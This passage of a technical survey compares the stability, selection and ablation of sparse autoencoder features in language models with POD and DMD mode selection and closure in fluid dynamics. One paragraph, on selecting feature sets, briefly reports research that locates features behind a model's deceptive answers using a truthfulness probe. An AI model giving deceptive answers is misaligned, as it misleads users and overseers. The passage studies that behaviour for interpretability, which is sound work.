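Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, using the same data in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it had a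 match in at most 5%.

By this measure, 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, with an average return rate of about 75%. The difference from Paulo and Belrose's figures has several possible causes, including the model, the layer output studied, the number of features, and the requirement that encoder vectors match too, and a percentage of shared features is hard to interpret without these details. The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching matters little, because both papers found nearly the same matches with either method.

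Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features and sets of unstable features four times as large. Removing the stable sets did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable features fired less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable features), but the unstable sets still accounted for more firings because they were four times as large. This comparison applies to typical features, and a dominant direction such as PC1 can reverse it at the very top of a ranking.

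Explanations of unstable features also tended to describe the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

Gerasimov and colleagues found, however, that the unstable features were not random directions. They took the unstable decoder directions from one run and computed the r-dimensional subspace that captured the most variance. For a range of r, this subspace captured the unstable directions of other runs almost as well as those runs' own best subspaces did. This agreement is stronger evidence of shared structure when r is small. The unstable directions have an effective rank of 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and a random subspace of 460 dimensions would already capture, on average, 60% of a vector's squared length.

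The effect also appeared in artificial data. Each input was the sum of 8 features drawn from 100 in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but directions in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. When several features from the plane are active together, their sum is a single vector in the plane, and other pairs of directions can often reconstruct it just as well.

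This resembles POD modes with nearly equal energies, where the data determine a subspace but not the directions within it, though the comparison is an inference. POD users can see the problem in the eigenvalues of a single run, but SAEs have no such spectrum, so their users have to retrain to detect it.

The type of SAE affects how many features are unstable:

| SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
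|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty gives the most stable features but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU is a better compromise. At 90.2% of variance explained, it has a third as many unstable features as TopK, though it uses more active features. Longer training helps only up to a point, and about 8% of the features in the main TopK setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

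### Do SAEs find canonical units?

An SAE with a larger dictionary can learn new features or rearrange old ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define canonical units as unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). They test for completeness and atomicity.

Stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by inserting features from a larger one. The experiments used eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768. Adding a feature whose cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 usually reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Adding features above the threshold usually increased the error, because they duplicated features the smaller SAE already had. Using them to replace those similar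 features avoided the duplication and, on average, improved the reconstruction.

The threshold is only a shortcut for sorting features by their effect on the error. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 after looking at the data, and 0.4 for Gemma Scope. Applying 0.7 to every model would therefore sort some features wrongly.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE split a feature for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Sparsity encourages an SAE to combine concepts into one feature, as with "red triangle" in the previous section.

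The stitching result is good evidence that small SAEs are incomplete. The Einstein result is harder to interpret. A sum of other directions approximates the Einstein direction, but the language model might still use "Einstein" as a unit when it retrieves facts about him. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist and recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task.

### Making features consistent

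Gerasimov and colleagues survey several methods for making SAEs agree with one another. Archetypal SAEs, from Fel and colleagues (2025), anchor the decoder directions to archetypes derived from the data, which limits how much the seed can change them. Chen and colleagues assign features to groups with different target firing frequencies. Wang and colleagues train features in a fixed order, so that the first few must reconstruct the activation as well as possible. Cho and colleagues train on text that the model generated, because outside text may be unlike anything in its training data.

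Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and remained competitive on SAEBench. But some features became less stable during longer training, which suggests that less stable features help with reconstruction.

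Agreement alone is a weak goal because fixing the seed is enough to achieve it. A consistency method is more convincing if it also improves something it was not designed to improve, such as the effect of interventions on new prompts.

Two dictionaries may also disagree without either being wrong. Bhalla and colleagues argued in 2026 that a concept with several dimensions can have more than one valid SAE basis. For example, Engels and colleagues found GPT-2 features that together arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE could cover a circle with directions starting at any angle, and the reconstruction error might be the same whatever the angle. This argument applies only where the dictionaries span the same space and reconstruct it equally well.

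### Stable components can be irrelevant, and unstable ones real

Recurrence provides some evidence, and in one case it revealed a fault that explanation scores did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automated explanations could still score highly.

But components can also recur because a method makes the same mistake every time. The sine waves set by the length of a line return with every new record, and so do the axes of the planet's orbit. In Delisle and Tan's tests, adding an L1 penalty made most of GPT-2's top 50 features recur, yet most of those features were still partly aligned with PC1. Absorption could recur too, since sparsity favours it under any seed. Even a stable feature may have no effect on the output the user cares about.

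Conversely, SAEs can fail to find real features consistently, as they did with the 20 features that researchers had put in the artificial plane. Rare features are at particular risk because they appear in few training examples. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the functional behaviour of a whole SAE does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

Instability undermines some claims about components but not others. If adding a decoder direction reliably makes a model refuse a request, the direction has that effect on the model even if no other SAE finds it. But the claim that the model has 40 features for refusal is justified only if the same 40 reappear when the data, seed or dictionary changes.

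### How to run the test

The following procedure combines these methods. The subspace formula and the group example are inferences from linear algebra.

1. **Retrain.** Train several SAEs with different seeds on the same data, and at least one more on separate text. Changing the seed tests the training, while changing the text tests the sample, as North's rule does for POD. With only four extra runs, a feature that returns half the time still has a 6% chance of appearing in all of them. With ten, the chance is 0.1%.
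2. **Match.** For each feature, find the closest decoder direction in every other run and keep the sign of the cosine. Report the share of runs above 0.7, then repeat with a lower and a higher threshold. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 45 degrees, so also check that the matched features fire on the same tokens.
3. **Compare subspaces.** Group the features that do not recur, for instance by their decoder directions or by how often they fire together. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases for an r-dimensional group in each of two runs, their overlap is ‖UᵀV‖²/r, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages r/n for random ones in n dimensions. Keep the groups small, because a dictionary with more features than dimensions can span the whole space.
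4. **Rank the groups.** If a group's subspace recurs, score its features together, then ablate them together to check the score.

Suppose a group of SAE features contributes the vector (3, 4) to an activation, and the gradient of the output is (1, 1). One SAE uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with activations of 3 and 4, so the features' scores, activation times gradient, are 3 and 4. Another SAE uses the single direction (0.6, 0.8) with an activation of 5, so its one feature scores 7. The rankings of individual features disagree, but the group's total score is 7 in both SAEs, and zeroing the whole group removes the same vector from the activation.

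## Choosing a set and accounting for what is left out

A ranking orders components, but the user usually needs a set, such as eight modes for a reduced-order model or the features behind one behaviour of a language model. The first r POD modes are the best set of r for reconstruction because their energies add. Most other scores do not add this way, so the best set of r components may not be the top r in the ranking. Components left out of the set can also affect those in it, and the user has to account for that.

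### Why the top r may be a poor set

Suppose we want to rebuild the vector (3, 2, 0), which has a squared length of 13, from two of the unit directions (1, 0, 0), (0.96, 0, 0.28) and (0, 1, 0). Individually, these directions capture 9, 8.3 and 4 of the 13. The top two point in nearly the same direction, so together they capture only 9, while the first and third together capture all 13.

Other components are useful only in pairs. If the target is (0, 1, 0), the directions (0.96, 0.28, 0) and (−0.96, 0.28, 0) capture 8% each, while (0, 0.6, 0.8) captures 36%. But the first two directions together rebuild the target exactly, because their large first coordinates cancel when added. The top-ranked direction combined with either of them captures only 39%. Cancellation can also make a component look too important, as it did for the GPT-2 features that shared one dominant direction.

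### Amplitude overrates short-lived DMD modes

DMD approximates the snapshot at step t as

x_t ≈ Σⱼ αⱼ μⱼᵗ φⱼ

where φⱼ is a mode of unit length, μⱼ is its eigenvalue and αⱼ is its amplitude at the first snapshot. Ranking modes by |αⱼ| therefore ranks them by their strength at a single instant. Bronstein and colleagues list several alternatives. Tu and colleagues weight the amplitude by the size of the eigenvalue, and Kou and Zhang add up each mode's contribution over time. The table compares such scores for two modes over 100 snapshots. Mode A starts at 10 and halves at every step, while mode B stays at 2.

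| Score | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial amplitude | 10 | 2 |
| Initial amplitude times the size of the eigenvalue | 5 | 2 |
| Amplitude summed over the record | 20 | 200 |
| Squared amplitude summed over the record | 133 | 400 |

Summing over the record changes the order here, although multiplying once by the eigenvalue does not. Ranking by initial amplitude also places growing modes too low. A mode that starts at an amplitude of 0.1 and grows by 5% per step reaches 12.5 by the last snapshot.

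Das, Marzocca and Levinski (2024) point out in *Parsimonious Dynamic Mode Decomposition* that the simplest way to compute amplitudes uses only the first snapshot, which may not be a combination of the modes if the data are noisy or nonlinear. Every score in the table also treats modes separately, although DMD modes can overlap.

### Sparsity-promoting DMD

Jovanović, Schmid and Nichols (2013), in *Sparsity-promoting dynamic mode decomposition*, choose the modes together. They measure the error over the whole record as

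J(α) = ‖X − ΦD_αV‖²

where the columns of Φ are the modes, D_α is a diagonal matrix of amplitudes, and row j of V contains 1, μⱼ, μⱼ², and so on. Ideally they would add a charge for each nonzero amplitude, but finding the minimum would then mean searching through combinations of modes. They use the sum of absolute amplitudes instead:

minimise J(α) + γ Σⱼ |αⱼ|

This problem is convex, so an algorithm can find the global minimum. A larger γ leaves fewer modes.

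The method handles redundancy because J contains a term for every pair of modes, equal to the overlap of their patterns multiplied by the overlap of their time signals. If two modes are similar in both respects, keeping one leaves little for the other to explain, so the penalty can remove the second.

The penalty also shrinks the amplitudes of the modes it keeps. With one mode and J = (α − 3)², a penalty of 2|α| moves the best amplitude from 3 to 2. Jovanović and colleagues therefore use the penalised problem only to select modes. They then fix the amplitudes of the unselected modes at zero and minimise J again without the penalty, which in this example restores the amplitude to 3.

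They tested the method on three flows and reported the error as a percentage of the data's total length, so a 10% error means that 1% of the squared length is missing. The first was a simulated channel flow at a Reynolds number of 10,000, with 100 snapshots and 26 DMD modes. Eighteen modes did almost as well as all 26, and cutting them to 13 raised the error by only 1.3 percentage points. Going from 13 to 12 added about 3 points, but going from 12 to 6 added only another 2.5. Going from three to two added almost 10, because three modes can include one for the fast motion in the centre, one for the slow motion near the walls and one unstable wave. With a single mode, the method kept the unstable wave, which also had the largest amplitude.

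In the other two flows, the largest amplitudes were misleading. One was a simulated supersonic jet that screeches because oscillating shocks send sound back to the nozzle, where it triggers new disturbances. Jovanović and colleagues used 257 snapshots of a region with 8 million grid cells. The largest amplitudes belonged to strongly damped modes, which the method dropped. With three modes, the method kept the mean flow and a pair at a dimensionless frequency of 0.3104. The screech frequency measured from a record ten times as long was about 0.3.

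The last flow was a laboratory jet passing between two cylinders, recorded every 4 milliseconds. The method again dropped large, rapidly decaying modes and kept much smaller ones that lasted. The three-mode version of the jet swayed at 7.99 Hz, close to the 7.81 Hz measured at a single point. The error was larger than in the two simulations, perhaps because of measurement noise.

Das and colleagues identify two weaknesses in sparsity-promoting DMD. The user has to find a suitable range of γ by trial and error, and this range varies widely between datasets. The method also tends to keep too many modes when the data are noisy. They propose a greedy search that repeatedly adds the mode best aligned with the remaining error, and they report that it identifies modes more accurately in noise. But a greedy search can miss the best pair. In the example with the target (0, 1, 0), it would start with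 the direction that captures 36%, which is not in that pair.

### A penalty per mode and a penalty per input

Sparsity-promoting DMD and SAEs can both use an L1 penalty, but they apply it to different quantities. DMD has one amplitude per mode for the whole record, because the eigenvalue determines how the mode evolves from there. Setting that amplitude to zero removes the mode from every snapshot. An SAE has a separate activation for every feature on every token, so the penalty can set a feature to zero on one token and leave it active on the next. The SAE penalty therefore limits how many features are active at once but does not choose a small dictionary.

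The two penalties also treat rare events differently. A short burst in a flow has to justify the cost of a mode by reducing the error over the whole record, so the method tends to drop it. A rare SAE feature incurs a penalty only when it fires. To make an SAE choose a small set for a whole dataset, one could penalise each feature's root-mean-square activation over all tokens instead, although this would also tend to remove rare features. (This comparison is an inference from the two loss functions.)

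### Choosing POD modes for a nonlinear decoder

The first r POD modes are optimal only if the reconstruction is linear. Suppose two modes have amplitudes a and b, where b is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and a = 10(b² − 2/3). The amplitudes are uncorrelated, and a has 97% of the energy, so POD ranks it first. But if only one mode can be kept, b is the better choice for a nonlinear decoder, which can calculate a exactly from b but cannot recover the sign of b from a.

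In *Sparse POD Mode Selection and Manifold Dimensionality Reduction with Neural Networks*, Koike, Mohan and colleagues (2026) train a decoder that adds a neural network's correction to the usual weighted sum of modes. They give each of 100 candidate modes one weight and put an L1 penalty on the weights. A constraint also disconnects any mode with zero weight from the network. They raise the penalty until 15 modes remain, then retrain the decoder without the penalty, much as Jovanović and colleagues refit their amplitudes.

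For a bump moving along a line, the selected modes reduced the error by a factor of about 100,000 compared with the first 15. For a chaotic wave equation, the two sets did about equally well, although modes 60 and 56 had the most weight in the selected set. The most realistic test was a turbulent channel flow, with separate models for two components of velocity. For velocity along the channel, the relative error was 0.00066 with the selected modes and 0.00077 with the leading ones, whereas ordinary POD levelled off at about 0.04, so most of the improvement over POD came from the decoder. For velocity towards or away from the wall, selection mattered more, reducing the error by 33%, and nine of the 15 selected modes were numbered between 43 and 60.

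These errors come from the same 1,000 snapshots that Koike and colleagues used to fit the decoder. They also measure only reconstruction, so they do not show whether the selected modes would make a good reduced-order model.

### Choosing modes for drag and lift

In *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) select POD modes by their effect on a chosen output. They train a neural network to predict the drag or lift on a cylinder from 150 mode amplitudes, then use its gradients to score the modes. Mode 3 accounts for about 85% of the influence on drag, and mode 2 for about 96% of the influence on lift. They conclude that modes 2, 3 and 4 are enough for both outputs, which leaves out mode 1, the mode with the most energy.

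They also average the product of the gradients for each pair of modes. A positive value means that increasing either amplitude changes the output in the same direction, and a negative value means that the effects oppose each other. For drag, modes 3 and 4 reinforce each other, while modes 3 and 6 are opposed. But the sign of a POD mode is arbitrary and depends on the software, and reversing mode 4 would turn its reinforcement of mode 3 into opposition. Only the size of these values is unaffected by that choice.

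There is a deeper problem with the scores. The wake is periodic, so every amplitude depends on the phase of the cycle. The same lift curve can be written as a function of different sets of amplitudes, and the data cannot determine which one the network should learn. The last 20% of the record, which Yang and colleagues used as a test, comes from the same cycle and would not expose a wrong choice. Their accurate predictions show that three modes are enough to reconstruct the forces on this cycle, but the 85% and 96% partly reflect how the network divided the credit. (This objection is an inference from the earlier theorems about recorded states and gradients.)

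### Selecting and ablating feature sets

Researchers often want to find a circuit in a language model, a set of components that together produce one behaviour. They ablate a set of SAE features by subtracting all of the features' contributions zⱼdⱼ at once.

The selection step can resemble sparsity-promoting DMD. Tiwari and colleagues, who studied deceptive answers, gave each feature one weight between 0 and 1 for the whole dataset. They fitted the weights with an L1 penalty so that the weighted contributions reproduced their truthfulness probe's output. Thirty features had weights above 0.5, and they ablated the top 16. The penalty excludes features that are redundant for the probe, which may differ from those that are redundant for the model's answers.

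Single ablations are a poor guide to the effect of removing a set. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites an earlier study by Kendiukhov that ablated 20 pairs of features in a model of gene activity. Every pair had a smaller effect than the sum of its two single effects. The 2026 paper extended the test to eight groups of three features, using 200 cells for each, and found that redundancy increased with group size.

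The top 50 features of Qwen-2.5-7B are a more complicated case. The table compares Delisle and Tan's joint ablations, described earlier, with the sums of their single ablations. Each figure is the increase in next-token loss, in nats.

| Part removed | Sum of 50 single ablations | All 50 together |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feature | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Part along PC1 | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Part outside PC1 | 5.07 | 1.98 |

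The last two rows show that the effects are not additive, although they look almost additive in the first row. Removing the parts along PC1 one at a time does little damage, but removing them together does sixteen times as much.

A joint ablation also needs a comparison with other sets. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) tested features for in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. Ablating nine features at the last token reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating random sets of nine, matched for how often and how strongly the features fire, left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type. This is good evidence that the model needs these features but does not show that they are enough to perform the task.

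### Does the set suffice, and is it necessary?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures the two properties separately. Let m(C) be the model's average score on a task when everything outside the set C is fixed at its mean. Write M for the whole model, ∅ for the empty set and C̄ for everything outside C. Then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

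A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour alone, and a completeness of 0, because nothing remains without it. (Lower is better for completeness, despite the name.)

Two small examples show why both faithfulness and completeness are needed. Suppose two features have activations z₁ = z₂ = 1, and ablation sets an activation to 0. If the output is the smaller of z₁ + z₂ and 1, the first feature alone has faithfulness and completeness of 1. It is sufficient but not necessary, because the second feature alone gives the same output. If the output is z₁z₂, both measures are 0, so the first feature is necessary but not sufficient. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the set leaves out a feature that was suppressing the right answer.

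The scores also depend on the type of ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports early experiments on networks whose weights are mostly zero. Activation patching, which swaps in activations from another input, made good scores easier to achieve but gave less satisfying circuits than replacing activations with their means. The circuits did not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. Reports of a faithfulness score therefore need to describe the ablation.

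The result of an ablation also depends on which system the researchers ablate. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses sparse regression to find links between SAE features. It tests the features by ablating them in the language model, but tests the links by setting coefficients to zero in a linear approximation of the model. The finding that a few links govern the prediction therefore applies to the approximation.

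### Closure in truncated flow models

Modes outside the set can control the ones inside it even if they have very little energy. In this example, a is a large structure and b is a small one:

da/dt = 0.1a − ab

db/dt = a² − 20b

The large structure gains energy from the mean flow and passes it to the small one, which dissipates it. Their amplitudes, a and b, settle at a² = 2 and b = 0.1, where the small structure has only 0.5% of the energy but accounts for all the dissipation. Dropping b from the model leaves da/dt = 0.1a, so a grows without limit, doubling about every seven time units.

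A closure is a correction term that replaces the effect of the missing modes. Here b adjusts quickly, so it stays close to a²/20, and substituting that value gives

da/dt = 0.1a − a³/20

This equation contains only the retained amplitude and settles at the right level. A constant correction would not work. Subtracting 0.1a, for instance, would stop the growth at every amplitude, including the smallest.

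Turbulence models usually add an eddy viscosity, which strengthens the viscous terms of the Galerkin equations. Protas and colleagues object to a constant eddy viscosity because it makes the retained modes behave like a laminar flow at a lower Reynolds number. A common alternative makes the viscosity proportional to the square root of the fluctuation energy, which guarantees bounded solutions. Other researchers fitted the viscosity as a function of time, but such a model cannot make predictions outside the fitting period. Protas and colleagues instead fitted it to data as a function of energy. For the wake of a simplified car body, their 100-mode model distributed energy among the modes more accurately than a model with the square-root formula.

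Missing dissipation may not be the only reason truncated models fail. Kaptanoglu, Callaham and colleagues note in *Promoting global stability in data-driven models of quadratic nonlinear dynamics* (2021) that other researchers blame the Galerkin projection itself, or the use of a fixed set of linear modes for flows that need very many. Kaptanoglu and colleagues add a term to the fitting procedure so that the learned model passes Schlegel and Noack's test for boundedness. This prevents a blow-up whatever its cause, but a bounded model can still settle at the wrong energy or frequency.

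### What an SAE leaves out

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to rebuild is partly predictable from the activation itself, so it is not just noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them and tested on the rest. The original activation predicted 70–95% of the variance in the squared length of the error and, depending on the SAE, 15–72% of the variance in the error vector itself.

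Missing features would produce such a pattern. If an SAE lacks a feature for some concept, the error contains the concept's direction multiplied by the concept's strength, and a linear map can often recover this from the activation. Engels and colleagues therefore split the error into a linear function of the activation and a nonlinear remainder. At the middle layers they studied, wider SAEs had a smaller linear part, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant if the number of active features did not change. At some other layers, the nonlinear part fell slightly. Larger SAEs mostly had trouble reconstructing the same tokens as smaller ones.

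One test of whether the nonlinear part also contained features was to train a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences are consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer missing features, but they do not rule out that it contains some.

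Both parts of the SAE's error affect the language model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the SAE's reconstruction, then added back one part of the error at a time. Each part reduced the next-token loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps reduced it slightly more for its size.

Researchers often report the share of the loss that a reconstruction recovers, which can make the remaining error look small. If the normal loss is 2 nats, deleting the activations raises it to 12, and using the reconstruction gives 2.1, the score is 99%. But in Delisle and Tan's tests, removing one of GPT-2's top 50 features had an average effect of about 0.1 nats, so the error can matter as much as the feature under study.

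It is less clear whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. Gurnee found in 2024 that they raised the loss more than random changes of the same length. Later work found no such difference when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another, which suggests that the model is unusually insensitive to the random directions Gurnee used.

Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the error. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best active features cut the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. SAE outputs from earlier components of the network predicted only 6–10% of the total error. These results are from 2024, and newer SAEs may leave different errors.

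### Why closure is only an analogy

In both fields, the discarded part affects the result. A reduced-order model runs forward in time without the full flow, so it has no access to the missing modes and its errors feed into the next step. An SAE user, by contrast, normally has the original activation and can calculate the error exactly. Zeroing a feature by subtracting zⱼdⱼ from that activation leaves the error in place, so the error doesn't need to be modeled. A network also has a fixed number of layers and no known energy balance in which the SAE error acts as a drain.

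The regression by Engels and colleagues is not a closure either. A closure can use only what the model retains, such as *a* in the example above, but their regression uses the full activation, including the part the SAE discarded.

The analogy is closer if someone replaces the activations at every layer with reconstructions, because the error at one layer then changes the input to the next. A correction that predicts each layer's error from the active features alone would play the role of a closure. It could be tested by whether the loss stays close to the original as more layers are replaced. (The comparison and the proposed test are inferences.)

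### How many to keep

The most common rule for POD is an energy threshold. The user keeps the smallest r for which

(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≥ θ

with θ often set to 0.99. Yang and colleagues report the number of modes needed for the cylinder wake at several thresholds, both for energy and for their influence scores.

| Share retained | By energy | By influence on drag | By influence on lift |
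|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 99.9% | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 99.99% | 13 | 9 | 6 |

The same threshold can require far more modes in a turbulent flow, such as the flow around the car body, where the first 100 modes held less than half the energy. An energy threshold also does not measure dissipation. In the closure example, a threshold of 99% would discard b and produce a model that grows forever.

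A second type of rule estimates which modes stand out from noise. Das and colleagues describe one by Gavish and Donoho, which discards singular values below a multiple of the median (about 2.86 times the median for a square matrix). This rule assumes that the noise is independent at every entry, and it removes directions indistinguishable from noise. It does not determine how many of the remaining modes a particular task needs.

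Plotting the error against the number of components is usually more informative than either rule. In the channel flow studied by Jovanović and colleagues, going from 12 modes to 6 raised the error only a little, while going from 3 to 2 raised it a lot, so they suggest 6 as a reasonable compromise. For a circuit, the corresponding plot shows faithfulness and completeness against the number of features. Balanced truncation gives an error bound before anyone runs the model, but SAE features have no such bound.

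The error in the plot should be measured on data that were not used to choose the set, under conditions that could reveal a bad choice. Later snapshots of a periodic wake are a weak test because they repeat the earlier ones. Disturbing the flow enough to push it off its cycle is a better test. So is changing the Reynolds number, which revealed the weakness of Ilak and Rowley's POD models.

The equivalent test for SAE features keeps the set, the output and the type of ablation fixed but changes the prompts. For example, if the set is meant to explain how a model names capitals, the new prompts should use other countries and wordings. The user can then compare the set's faithfulness and completeness with those of random sets matched for size and activity. If the set passes only with the original wording, it may be a circuit for that template rather than for naming capitals.
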